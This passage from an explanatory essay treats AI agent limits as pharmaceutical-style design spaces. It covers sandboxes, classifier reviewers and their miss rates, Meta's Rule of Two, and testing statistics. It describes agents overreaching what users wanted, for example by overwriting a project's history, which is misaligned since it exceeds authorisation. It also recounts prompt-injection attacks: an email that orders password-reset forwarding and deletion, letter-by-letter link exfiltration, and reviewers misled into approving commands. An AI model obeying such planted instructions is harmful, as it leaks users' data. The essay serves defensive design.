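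These rules can leave gaps. According to a University of Vermont guide, Claude Code can reach a file through its built-in file tools or through a program it starts from the shell, and a control on one path doesn't automatically cover the other. For example, a rule that keeps the built-in reader away from a password file might not stop a Python script from opening it.

A sandbox closes much of this gap because, as Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains, the operating system enforces it. But the shell sandbox on its own covers only shell commands, and Anthropic says it isn't enough for fully unattended work.

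Codex separates what the agent can technically do from when it must ask for approval. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent can by default change files only in its current workspace and has no network access. Even inside the workspace, sandboxed commands can't change some folders, including the one that holds Codex's own settings. Actions in outside applications need approval if the application labels them destructive, so this safeguard depends on applications labeling their actions accurately.

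When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI lets the agent reach expected network destinations, blocks certain others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. This is a working version of act, ask or abstain. It also avoids a boundary without width, because the destinations that need approval lie between those that are allowed and those that are blocked.

Both companies also let a model answer some requests in place of the user. In Claude Code's auto mode, reading files and editing inside the project need no review. A classifier model examines most other actions and allows or blocks each one. It applies more than twenty default rules that block actions such as mass deletion and sending internal data outside, and users can add rules and exceptions. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to stop and ask the user.

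OpenAI's reviewer can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions. It can approve high-risk actions only with clear authorisation from the user, and it refuses critical ones. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run.

| Source | Test | Bad actions the reviewer missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
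| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, after improvements | 7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 | Artificial cases of an agent doing too much | 9.7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 | Artificial attacks through planted instructions | 0.7% |

The classifier did far better on the 1,053 commands than Anthropic's paid testers, who refused 13.6% of them. The 17% figure comes from more realistic cases, but only 52 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but then gave too much weight to something the user had said. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

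Anthropic also accepted more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions. Its classifier has a fast first stage and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real overreaching actions. With both stages, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of the overreaching ones. The measurements show the error rates for each setting, but the company had to decide which rates were acceptable.

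Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse result from another test, in which auto mode missed 81% of risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. The account is second-hand and the scenarios were unusually hard, so 81% is a poor guide to everyday use. But many of the risky changes were file edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier, so a low classifier error rate does not cover them.

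### Instructions, judges and code

An organisation can put a limit in the agent's prompt, have a second model apply it, or build it into software outside any model. A shop might, for example, limit its agent's payments to 100 euros.

It could write this in the prompt. The agent would probably comply most of the time, but nothing would stop a 400-euro payment if it didn't. Anthropic says such instructions affect what Claude tries to do, not what Claude Code allows. Podala Narasimha goes further and designs his controls assuming an attacker has completely taken over the agent. A prompt can still express things that are hard to turn into code, such as "be generous when the delay was our fault", and it may reduce how often the agent runs into the other limits.

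A second model can also apply loosely worded limits, and the shop can measure how often it errs, but the measured rate holds only for cases like those in the test. Trębacz and colleagues report that people and AI systems misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees. To make its own classifier harder to mislead, Anthropic shows it only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, and withholds the agent's explanations and the content of files and web pages.

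The agent and its judge may also make the same mistakes. Ghanem proposes a ratio to measure this:

ρ = (rate at which bad actions get past both) ÷ (rate at which the agent proposes them × rate at which the judge misses bad actions from other sources)

If the refund agent proposes a wrong payment 2% of the time and the judge misses 10% of wrong payments that the testers wrote themselves, the shop would expect 0.2% of all payments to be wrong and get through. If the real figure is 0.6%, ρ is 3 and the shop has underestimated its losses by a factor of three. The risk is probably greatest when both models come from the same developer, as in Claude Code's auto mode. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports ρ in its account of its reviewer.

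Code outside the model can guarantee that an agent stays within a limit, provided that every route to the action passes through that code and its data is correct. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a product in which the agent holds only a limited credential for publishing code. A separate service adds the real credential only after checking that the agent is writing to the permitted branch of the project. The shop's payment service could enforce the 100-euro cap and check for earlier refunds in the same way.

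*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting such checks in one rule engine, separate from the agent's reasoning. The engine would take a description of the requester, action, resource and circumstances, and return a decision and any attached duties, such as getting a person's approval or keeping an audit record.

Code can only enforce conditions that someone has expressed as data. It can confirm that a payment is below 100 euros and that the order exists, but judging whether the courier's letter is genuine, or whether the customer meant a different order, requires interpretation, as in Sohail and Haider's wrong-client errors. For the refund agent, this suggests putting checks on amounts, totals and duplicates in code, and letting a second model block doubtful requests but not exceed the code's limits.

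### Where the limits come from

Enforcing a limit and justifying it are separate tasks. A payment service could enforce a 100-euro cap perfectly even if the right cap were 60. In drug manufacturing, companies support their limits with experiments. In the AI proposals, the limit usually comes from policy, which someone with authority wrote down, or from judgement, where a person or model weighs the case.

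The experiments so far mostly test enforcement. Sohail and Haider compared a system with and without its protections, but they took the permissions and validation rules from the existing application. The work on classifiers comes closer to a drug maker's method. Apollo Research's attacks exposed weak spots, Anthropic made changes, and Apollo tested again with attacks Anthropic had never had access to. But Anthropic still chose how many misses to accept.

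| Proposal or product | Source of its limits | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation envelope (Armesto and Kolb) | Rules written by the organisation; severity thresholds left open | Policy, plus judgement where conditions are uncertain |
| Typed action contracts (Sohail and Haider) | The application's existing permissions and validation rules | Policy; an experiment tested enforcement only |
| Agent Operating Envelope (Cuneo and colleagues) | A decision by the organisation after required tests | Policy; experiments required but not yet carried out |
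| Bounded autonomy level (Ghanem) | Five criteria, with "high" and "low" set by a named person | Judgement, recorded as policy |
| Tiers by environment (Podala Narasimha) | A fixed table of action types and environments | Policy |
| Risk-based autonomy (Microsoft) | Risk classes, with a rating from the agent's own plan | Policy, plus the agent's judgement |
| Unified policy architecture (Raghav and colleagues) | Rules written by the organisation | Policy |
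| Rules and sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex | Developers' defaults and users' settings | Policy |
| Model reviewers in Claude Code and Codex | Written criteria that a model applies to each action | Judgement; experiments measure errors and guide revisions |

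## Why are separate limits on each variable not enough?

Most limits in current proposals for agents apply to one variable at a time, such as the size of a payment or the use of a tool. An organisation might test these limits the same way, by changing one variable and holding the others fixed. That works only if the variables don't interact. When the safe range of one depends on the value of another, as with press force and mixing time in the tablet factory, two limits can each have good evidence and still permit a combination that fails.

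ICH Q8(R2) does not accept a combination of proven acceptable ranges as a design space. The experiments behind each range vary one setting while holding the others at their targets, so the ranges "may lack an understanding of interactions", according to EMA's *ICH Q8, Q9 and Q10 Questions and answers (R5)* (2025). A company can still register separate ranges for some parts of a process and a design space for others.

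### What a fourth run reveals

Oberleitner, Zahel and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Design of Experiments Using an Integrated Process Model*, simulated a drug process with four steps and wrote an equation for each. The equation for the second step shows how one-at-a-time testing can mislead. Leaving out the material that arrives from the first step, and holding one of the three settings at its target, it becomes:

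y = 3.4 + 0.5A + 0.3B + 0.7AB

A and B are the other two settings, coded as −1 for low and +1 for high. The result y is a quality measure with an upper limit, such as the amount of an impurity, so higher is worse. The last term is the interaction.

| | B low | B high |
|---|---|---|
| A low | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| A high | 2.9 | 4.9 |

Suppose the limit is 3.5 (an invented figure). An engineer who varies one setting at a time might start with both low, then raise A alone, then raise B alone. All three runs pass, and each increase makes the product purer. But the equation gives 4.9 when both settings are raised, the worst result in the table. If the two improvements added up, the result would be 3.3 − 0.4 − 0.8 = 2.1.

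A factorial experiment tests every combination of the chosen levels. Here that takes a fourth run, which shows that the effect of A depends on B. Raising A lowers the impurity by 0.4 when B is low but increases it by 2.4 when B is high. Without an interaction, the two changes would be equal, and a chart of the results would show parallel lines. ICH's guideline includes a set of such charts for a drying step, in which the grains' initial moisture interacts with temperature, but neither interacts with grain size.

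Testing every combination of k settings at two levels each takes 2^k runs, which is 32 for five settings and 1,024 for ten. Companies therefore usually run only part of the full set. Oberleitner and colleagues count 20 possible effects for five settings: five from single settings, ten from pairs and five from curvature. In their experience, about 20 to 40% of possible effects matter. In their simulations, choosing new runs based on earlier results cut the number of experiments by more than half.

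PharmTech's *Statistical Considerations in Design Space Development (Part II of III)* describes screening experiments, which are small experiments that identify the settings that matter most. A company can use one to draw the boundary of a design space, but may need a fuller experiment to understand interactions. Tests at only two levels also can't show whether the response curves between them, so experimenters often add runs at the midpoint. A company can't skip this work by asserting that its settings are independent, because EMA's 2017 questions and answers require it to justify that claim.

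### A curved region and the rectangle inside it

An appendix to EMA's *ICH guideline Q8 (R2) on pharmaceutical development* (2017) shows a region in which two settings interact. Both settings belong to granulation, where a factory binds powder into larger grains before pressing it into tablets. Their names in the guideline are parameter 1 and parameter 2, without units, but one could be the amount of water. The target is for more than 80% of the drug to dissolve.

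The company uses its experiments to predict dissolution for every pair of values, and draws a curved line where the prediction is 80%. When parameter 1 is 46, parameter 2 may range from 0 to 1.5. When parameter 2 is 0.8, parameter 1 may range from 43 to 54. Each range applies to a single value of the other parameter. Combining them would produce a box with parameter 1 from 43 to 54 and parameter 2 from 0 to 1.5, but neither range provides evidence about the corners of that box, such as 54 with 1.5.

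The guideline also offers a smaller, rectangular design space in which parameter 1 runs from 44 to 53 and parameter 2 from 0 to 1.1. The rectangle excludes some usable settings. With parameter 1 at 46, it excludes parameter 2 values between 1.1 and 1.5, more than a quarter of the range that works. With parameter 2 at 0.8, it excludes one unit at each end of the usable range for parameter 1.

A company may still prefer the rectangle for what the guideline calls "operational simplicity". An operator can check each setting against its own limits without solving an equation. The application can also be simpler, because a company generally doesn't have to submit its regression model (the fitted equation) for this simpler, linear kind of region, according to EMA's *Questions and Answers on level of detail in the regulatory submissions*, written with the FDA.

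The rectangle is written as a pair of separate limits. The company can trust it because it studied the combinations first and then chose both limits to fit inside the region that worked. Writing down an envelope as separate limits is reasonable, but setting each limit without studying the combinations is a poor way to find one.

A second example in the guideline adds another quality attribute, friability, which is how easily a tablet crumbles. The settings that give good dissolution differ from those that give a firm tablet, and the proposed design space is the overlap. With a third setting, the company can draw the chart at several values of that setting, such as low, middle and high, or describe the whole region with equations.

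### A cap on the day's refunds

Suppose the shop decides that its refund agent may pay out at most 4,000 euros a day, the most it can afford to lose before somebody checks the accounts. The manager first varies the amount per refund while keeping the number at the usual 20 a day, and finds that amounts up to 200 euros stay within the limit, since 20 × 200 = 4,000. She then varies the number while keeping the amount at the usual 40 euros, and finds that up to 100 refunds a day stay within it.

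Both ranges are correct, but if the payment software enforces only these two limits, the agent can pay 100 refunds of 200 euros in one day. That is 20,000 euros, five times the cap.

| Total paid in a day | 20 refunds | 50 refunds | 100 refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 euros each | 800 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 80 euros each | 1,600 | 4,000 | 8,000 (over the cap) |
| 200 euros each | 4,000 | 10,000 (over the cap) | 20,000 (over the cap) |

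The manager's tests covered only the first row and the first column, where every total is within the cap. To find the true region, let a be the amount of each refund and n the number of refunds that day. The total is a × n, so the region contains every pair for which

a × n ≤ 4,000

The largest permitted number is therefore 4,000 ÷ a. It halves whenever the amount doubles, which gives the region a curved edge.

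A pair of separate limits is safe if the two limits multiply to no more than 4,000. For example, the shop could allow up to 50 refunds a day of up to 80 euros each. These limits easily cover the usual 20 refunds of 40 euros. But they exclude a single 150-euro refund on a quiet day, and also 90 refunds of 40 euros after a courier loses a vanload of parcels, although both days would stay within the cap. Limits of 160 euros and 25 refunds would allow the 150-euro refund but not the 90 smaller ones. The best pair of limits depends on which kind of day the shop expects.

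Simplicity is a weaker reason to choose a rectangle here than in a factory. Payment software can add up a day's refunds as easily as it can check two separate limits. It can also handle refunds of different sizes by requiring that their sum not exceed 4,000 euros. When limits only require arithmetic, the shop can use the full region with almost no extra work.

However, the formula is too loose on individual refunds, because it permits one of 4,000 euros, far above anything the manager tested. The shop might accept losing 4,000 euros across many small errors but not in one payment to a fraudster. If so, it has a second requirement, and its envelope contains only the combinations that meet both, as with dissolution and friability. For example, the shop could cap the day's total at 4,000 euros and each refund at 200.

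The shop can't calculate the boundary for the agent's other variables. Suppose it tolerates ten wrong payments per thousand, and the agent makes two when accounts are old and requests contain only fixed form fields. New accounts alone raise the figure to five, and outside text alone, such as a courier's letter, raises it to six. With both a new account and a courier's letter, it could be 40, because many fraudsters open an account and forge a letter for the same claim. These figures are invented, but testing one variable at a time couldn't rule them out. The shop would have to test the combination, with enough requests to measure a rare error.

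### Permissions that are dangerous together

An agent's permissions can interact in the same way, even when each one is either on or off. For example, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* against giving one agent the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally.

The danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. Language models can't reliably tell their user's instructions from instructions in an email or web page. In Willison's example, an email tells a person's assistant to forward the password reset messages in the inbox to the attacker and then delete them. The theft needs all three permissions. An agent without access to private data has none to leak. If it reads only trusted material, the attacker can't give it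 instructions, and if it can't communicate externally, it can't send the data out.

Tests of pairs would therefore miss this kind of theft. Three permissions that are each on or off give eight combinations. A common way to halve a factorial experiment would test only four of these, no permissions and each of the three pairs, and all four would pass. The 20 effects that Oberleitner and colleagues count for five settings also leave out interactions among three or more settings. A team testing an agent's permissions can't ignore three-way effects, as drug makers often can. Willison found the combination by working out how an attack would proceed, which is closer to predicting a mill's behaviour from physics than to running experiments on it.

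Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a general version of the problem. If two capabilities unlock a forbidden one only together, two agents that hold one each are both safe, but a system that combines them is not. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have known for decades that attackers can combine permissions, so the paper's main contribution is to describe the boundary precisely. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) also concludes that the safety of a system can't follow from the safety of its individual agents.

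An organisation could use that description to write a permissions envelope, by listing the smallest forbidden combinations and rejecting any set of permissions that contains one. The trifecta would be one entry on the list. In Spera's model, removing a capability from a safe set always leaves it safe, but adding one can complete a forbidden combination. The organisation therefore needs to check each new tool against everything the agent already has.

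Spera also examined 900 recorded runs from two public collections of tasks that use several tools. In 42.6% of them, at least one step needed several capabilities at once. Joint dependencies are therefore common in agents' work, though the figure doesn't measure how many are dangerous. Most are presumably harmless, such as when a travel agent needs both a price and a visa check before booking a flight.

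### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's warning into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties within a session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs (A).
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data (B).
- It can change state, meaning alter something outside itself, or communicate externally (C).

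If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a fresh session between them, the agent should not act autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developers need another reliable check.

Meta describes a way to remove each property from an email assistant. It could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment without real data, or send messages only to trusted recipients unless a person approves the draft. An agent may also change its configuration partway through a session. For example, it could browse the internet and then gain access to internal systems, as long as it permanently loses the ability to communicate at that moment. The safe set of permissions then depends on what the agent has already read.

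The refund agent has all three properties whenever a request includes a courier's letter. It reads text that a stranger may have written, it can look up orders and use the payment tool, and it sends money. Under the Rule of Two, the manager would have to approve those refunds. If the form accepts only an order number and a reason from a menu, a customer can still lie but can't give the model instructions, so the agent no longer has property A and could issue refunds without approval. Ghanem's criteria separate these two cases in the same way.

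Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because it covers attacks that make an agent delete or alter something, as well as data theft. But he objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe", because an agent that reads hostile text and can change things could do damage without access to private data.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes every sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without B could change things only where it doesn't matter, such as in an isolated sandbox. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk" in the diagram. The reply answers the objection but makes the rule depend on how well an organisation identifies its sensitive systems. A shop that classified its customer database as sensitive but forgot its payment tool could follow the rule and still lose money.

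Meta says the rule isn't enough alone. It doesn't address an agent's ordinary mistakes, and a user may approve a warning without reading it. The rule is also coarse, like the rectangle in the dissolution example. Being able to message only the shop's manager is less dangerous than being able to email anybody, but the rule's yes-or-no test treats the two alike.

Later products have tried to remove one of the three permissions and to make the combination less dangerous. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which Willison (2026) reviewed in June, restricts the network requests through which ChatGPT could leak data, but it doesn't stop hostile instructions from reaching the model. Willison approved because the restriction doesn't rely on an AI model's judgement, although OpenAI's security chief says the mode is not suitable for everyone because it reduces functionality.

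Anthropic took the other approach with Claude Code's auto mode. In an evaluation it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three recent models. An Anthropic employee said the company should have titled its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison wanted more independent confirmation and doubted that auto mode could catch a malicious software package disguised as a routine part of running a project's tests. If the result holds up, some combinations that the Rule of Two forbids could become acceptable, at least for the tested models and kinds of attack.

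### Which variables belong in the region?

A rule about combinations works only if its variables describe what the agent can do. Willison reports an attack from July 2026 on Claude's tool for opening web pages. The tool could open addresses the user had typed, addresses a search had returned, and links on pages it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a link for every letter and told the agent to find the user's profile by following the links. Each page request revealed one more letter to Paul, who obtained the user's name, home city and employer this way. The agent could therefore send information out by opening pages, even though this had looked like reading. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on the pages it opened.

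Microsoft's Copilot Cowork had a similar weakness. It could send emails to the user's own inbox without approval. Opening one of these seemingly harmless emails could send data to an attacker, because the emails could contain images from outside websites.

In both cases, the developers had a variable for outward communication but gave it the wrong value. Developers can also omit a variable, and Oberleitner and colleagues' equation shows the effect. The four results in the table are for a third setting, C, held at its target. The full equation adds 0.5C + 0.4AC. If C moves to its high value, the result for high A and low B rises from 2.9 to 3.8 and fails the invented limit of 3.5. The result for low A and high B barely changes, from 2.5 to 2.6. An engineer who never varied C would have correct results for that one value but wouldn't know that the boundary moves when C changes.

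Companies normally use risk assessment to identify the critical settings and concentrate on them. European reviewers questioned this approach when they assessed the first antibody that a company had developed with extensive use of quality by design, a breast cancer drug whose description matches Perjeta. Luciani, Galluzzo and colleagues, several of whom worked for European regulators, describe the discussions in *Implementing quality by design for biotech products* (2015). The reviewers considered it very important for the design space to include the non-critical settings too.

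They were concerned that several non-critical settings might change at once. Suppose a product fails if an impurity rises by more than 1.0 unit, and the company calls a setting non-critical if it adds less than 0.4 (invented figures). Three non-critical settings that each add 0.35 would together add 1.05, which exceeds the limit even if the settings don't interact. If the design space left them out, the company might change all three without anyone considering their combined effect.

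The label "non-critical" also depends on how far the company varied the setting. The reviewers debated what to do when a company studies only a narrow range and finds no effect. This may do no harm if the factory always stays within that range. But neither the company nor the regulator knows how close the process is to the edge of failure, and testing a wider range might have revealed a critical effect.

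EMA's 2017 answers are less strict. A company may leave a setting out of the formal design space if it has shown that the setting isn't critical within the range it studied. It must still specify a target or range for that setting in its application, and the design space may depend on the setting staying there. This seems a reasonable compromise, because the company doesn't need to map every minor setting but still can't let the ones it leaves out vary freely.

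The shop can likewise keep the language model's version, instructions and set of tools fixed, and state that the envelope holds only for those. It should also record whom the agent is acting for. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential can give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised. For example, the agent may be allowed to prepare a refund when a manager asks for it, but not when a temporary employee does.

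The shop can't control how customers word their letters. It has to either test the agent on a wide variety of letters, including hostile ones, or keep free text outside the envelope and send requests that contain it to the manager.

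## How likely must success be inside the boundary, and how much testing shows it?

The dissolution chart in ICH's guideline has its boundary where the company's model predicts that 80% of the drug will dissolve. That prediction is an average, and real batches fall on both sides of it because powders and machines vary, so a factory that runs on the boundary will make many batches that fail. ICH defines a design space by its "assurance of quality", but Lebrun, Boulanger and colleagues (2012) point out in *A Bayesian Design Space for analytical methods based on multivariate models* that the guideline offers no practical method for calculating a design space. Both a company defining a design space and anyone approving an agent's envelope have to decide how likely success must be inside the boundary, and then show that the process or agent achieves it.

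### Half the batches fail on the line

If results vary symmetrically around their average, a setting whose average equals the limit produces failures half the time. Pharmaceutical Technology's *Statistical Considerations in Design Space Development (Part III of III)* (2010), by six statisticians from large drug companies, works through a case with one setting, B, and an impurity that must not exceed 1.00%. The fitted line is:

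impurity = 0.72 + 0.57B

B is coded, with −1 as its low value. The line reaches the limit of 1.00 at B = 0.49, so a region based on averages would run from −1 to 0.49. But when the experimenters set B to 0.50, three of the six results exceeded the limit. The statisticians therefore drew a second, higher line that leaves room for variation. It reaches 1.00 at B = −0.08, which makes the region 38% narrower.

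The problem gets worse with several quality attributes. Two averages can both be at their limits at a corner of the design space, where the boundaries for dissolution and friability cross. If the two attributes are independent, only a quarter of batches made there pass both tests. With k such attributes, the chance of passing every test is (1/2)^k, or about 3% for five.

But a tablet's attributes are rarely independent. A tablet pressed slightly too hard dissolves slowly but holds together well, while one pressed too lightly dissolves fast and crumbles. If press force causes most of the variation, far fewer than a quarter of batches will pass both tests at that corner. If the two attributes instead rose and fell together, up to half of batches would pass both.

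The correction matters less where results are far from the limit. If the impurity never rose above 0.3%, allowing for variation would probably not shrink the region.

### Drawing the region by probability

In 2008 John Peterson, a statistician at GlaxoSmithKline, proposed a definition that includes the probability of success:

design space = {x : P(all attributes within limits | x, data) ≥ R}

Here x is a combination of settings, and R is the lowest acceptable probability that a future batch will meet every limit. The probability depends on the data the company has observed. With fewer experiments, the company is less sure of its model, and the region shrinks.

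*What Your ICH Q8 Design Space Needs* (Peterson, Pharma Manufacturing, 2010) describes one way to calculate the probability. The company fits a model to its experimental results, uses that model to generate perhaps 10,000 sets of artificial results, and refits the model to each set. The spread among the refitted models shows how uncertain the original one is. For each combination of settings, the company then simulates many batches, including the ordinary variation between batches, and calculates the share that meets every limit. Each simulated batch has values for all the attributes, so this share also reflects how the attributes vary together.

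In Peterson's illustration, about 65% of the predicted batches meet the limits on both dissolution and friability at one setting, and about 90% do at another. He also describes an early study of a chemical reaction with four adjustable conditions, such as temperature and pressure, and four limits on purity. Even the best settings had only a 60 to 70% chance of meeting all four limits. Any region the researchers drew using averages would therefore have contained no setting with much more than a 70% chance, and probably many with a lower one.

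A later analysis of the same data found that the better settings would reach 95% or more with both a larger experiment and 30% less variation in the process. More experiments reduce uncertainty about the process but don't make it less variable. Similarly, a shop can test its refund agent until it knows the error rate precisely, but testing alone won't lower that rate.

Using probabilities doesn't always change the region much. Claycamp (2013), in *Statistical Methods for Establishing the Design Space and Control Within Design Space*, compared the two approaches on a tablet's dissolution at seven times. Claycamp worked at the FDA but was giving a personal view. The probability method removed only a small part of the range for one of the four settings. But it also showed that the chance of meeting the criteria at all seven times was only about 74%, which a chart of averages doesn't show.

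A company that knows these probabilities can also choose a better target. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality by Design for Preclinical In Vitro Assay Development*, imagine a baker who always bakes cookies at 175°C for 15 minutes. Tests show that the cookies are reliably good between 175 and 190°C and between 12 and 15 minutes. The baker's usual setting is at a corner of this region, where a slightly cool oven or an extra minute of baking takes the batch outside it, so the baker moves the target to 182°C and 13.5 minutes.

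### A region tested on living cells

In *Determination and validation of design space for mesenchymal stem cell cultivation processes*, Hirono, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested such a region against new experiments. They grew stem cells of a kind used in experimental therapies, and could vary the seeding density and harvest time. An acceptable culture had at least 50,000 cells but covered less than 80% of the available space, because crowding can harm the cells. They set R at 90%.

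Hirono and colleagues based their first region on an earlier experiment, but it included many conditions that failed when three other operators grew cells from the same lot. The new cells grew much more slowly. The team then estimated the growth rate again from 18 cultures by one of the three operators. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new culture's growth rate should fall, was 0.0244 to 0.0307 per hour. They included a condition in the new region only if cultures at both ends of this interval would meet the limits with at least 90% probability.

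They checked 99 combinations of density and harvest time against the other two operators' cultures.

| | Worked in the new experiments | Did not work |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the region | 11 | 1 |
| Outside the region | 18 | 69 |

They also drew a region from the new growth rate without the prediction interval. This region was larger and missed fewer of the conditions that worked, but it included more that didn't. Using the interval therefore made the region safer but left out 18 of the 29 conditions that worked. For a therapy, that loss seems reasonable, because a manufacturer needs only one good condition and a bad one could harm a patient.

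The method can also show that no acceptable region exists. When Hirono and colleagues estimated the growth rate from the third operator's cultures, which varied more, they could not reach some of their required probabilities under any condition. A chart of averages could still have shown an acceptable region.

Hirono and colleagues tested 12 cultures under each condition and counted the condition as working if at least 90% of them passed, which means 11 or 12. Even 12 passes out of 12 are compatible with a true failure rate of 22%. Someone testing an agent needs the same calculation.

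### What a clean test of an agent shows

Suppose the refund agent pays the wrong amount or the wrong person with probability p, and that each request is independent of the others. The chance that it handles n requests without an error is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the p for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

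Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 refunds without an error, the shop can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. If the rate were any higher, a run of 3,000 without an error would happen less than 5% of the time.

At an error rate of 0.1%, a shop that pays 50 refunds a day, or 18,250 a year, could still make about 18 wrong payments a year. Showing that the rate is lower takes far more testing.

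| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 50 refunds a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 6 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 20 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 164 years |

One failure in 3,000 trials would raise the upper bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%, and two would raise it to 0.21%.

The shop could generate test requests by computer instead of waiting for customers. A computer could probably produce three million in days, but somebody would have to establish the correct answer to each one, and the requests would have to vary in realistic ways.

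The rule also puts published tests of agents in proportion. None of these three tests recorded a failure.

| Test | Clean trials | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Permission filtering (Sohail and Haider) | 3 | 63% |
| Unsafe changes to data with all protections on (Sohail and Haider) | 25 | 11% |
| Prompt injection against three recent models (Trajectory Labs, for Anthropic) | 720 | 0.4% |

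The first figure is misleading by itself, because permission filtering is ordinary code and its logic is much better evidence than three trials. The 11% applies to tasks that Sohail and Haider mostly designed to provoke failures, so the rate in everyday use could be far lower. The 0.4% pools the three models. If Trajectory Labs divided its attempts equally among them, the bound for each model is about 1.2%, and that bound covers only attacks like the ones Trajectory Labs tried.

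### Why tablets need fewer tests

Hirono and colleagues needed 18 cultures to set their region, while the shop needs hundreds or thousands of refunds. This is mostly because a laboratory measures how far a result is from its limit. A tablet that dissolves to 95% is better evidence of a safe process than one that barely reaches the 80% limit, but a refund is either right or wrong.

Suppose the factory tests 30 tablets and finds that dissolution averages 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If dissolution follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the factory can be 95% confident that at least 99% of tablets exceed the 80% limit. This is a tolerance interval, one of the methods that Pharmaceutical Technology recommends for keeping a region away from its limits. A factory that recorded only "pass" or "fail" would have to test about 300 tablets without a failure to reach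 the same conclusion.

The saving depends on the assumed distribution. Peterson warns about "heavy tails", where extreme results are more common than the bell curve predicts, and "lurking variables", which are missing from the model and can change without notice. Either can make a predicted probability too optimistic. The shop could try a similar shortcut by having a second model score its confidence in each refund, but the shop would first need a large set of refunds with known right answers to show that low scores go with errors.

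A test that counts failures also rejects many good agents if it is too short. The shop tolerates ten wrong payments per thousand. It could require 300 trials with no errors, or run 1,000 trials and accept up to four errors. An agent exactly at the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing either test. The error rates below are the invented ones used earlier for old and new accounts.

| Type of request | Wrong payments per thousand | Chance of passing 300 clean trials | Chance of passing 1,000 trials with up to four errors |
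|---|---|---|---|
| Old account, fixed fields only | 2 | 55% | 95% |
| New account, fixed fields only | 5 | 22% | 44% |
| Old account, outside text | 6 | 16% | 28% |
| New account, outside text | 40 | almost 0% | almost 0% |

Both tests reliably reject the dangerous combination. The shorter test also rejects the safest type of request almost half the time, while the longer one nearly always accepts it. The two middle types are acceptable, but the shop would probably exclude them unless it ran several thousand trials of each. The stem-cell region left out 18 good conditions in much the same way.

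The shop also has to test each type of request separately, because an average over all four could hide the 4% error rate on requests from new accounts with letters.

### When 3,000 trials are worth 200

The rule of three assumes that each trial provides new information. This assumption easily fails, as it did in the stem-cell experiment, whose 99 conditions came from only 36 cultures that a microscope photographed every six hours. A culture that is growing well in one photograph will probably still be growing well in the next, so getting 11 of 12 conditions right is weaker evidence than getting 11 of 12 separate experiments right.

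An agent's tests often have the same structure. Suppose the shop collects 100 real letters and has a language model reword each one 30 times, which gives 3,000 test requests. If the agent understands the original letter, it will probably understand most of the variants. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective number of trials:

effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of variants in each group, and r measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With m = 30 and r = 0.5, the 3,000 requests count as about 194 independent ones. If none of them fails, the test supports a failure rate of at most 1.5%, fifteen times the 0.1% that the shop might have reported. If all the variants of a letter always had the same outcome, the requests would count as only 100, and the bound would be 3%.

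Running one request 3,000 times has a similar flaw. It is useful for measuring how much the agent's behaviour varies on that request, but it doesn't show how the agent handles other requests.

Repairs can also spoil a test. If the agent fails and the developers correct its instructions, a clean second run on the same requests shows mainly that they fixed those cases, so a fair test needs new requests. New requests don't fully solve the problem if the developers keep trying until the agent passes. An agent with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 300 trials without an error. If the changes between attempts make no real difference, the agent has an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. The shop should therefore decide beforehand how many attempts it will allow, and record all of them.

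In live use, errors often have a common cause. An average of 18 wrong refunds a year could mean one every three weeks, or all 18 in one afternoon because the model's supplier changed something or a fraudster found a letter that works. Such a cluster could exhaust the day's budget before anyone notices. A limit on the day's total protects the shop against this, which a low average error rate can't do. The rule of three is also of little use for estimating errors caused by people who deliberately search for the agent's weak points, because their requests don't resemble a random sample.

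### How high should R be?

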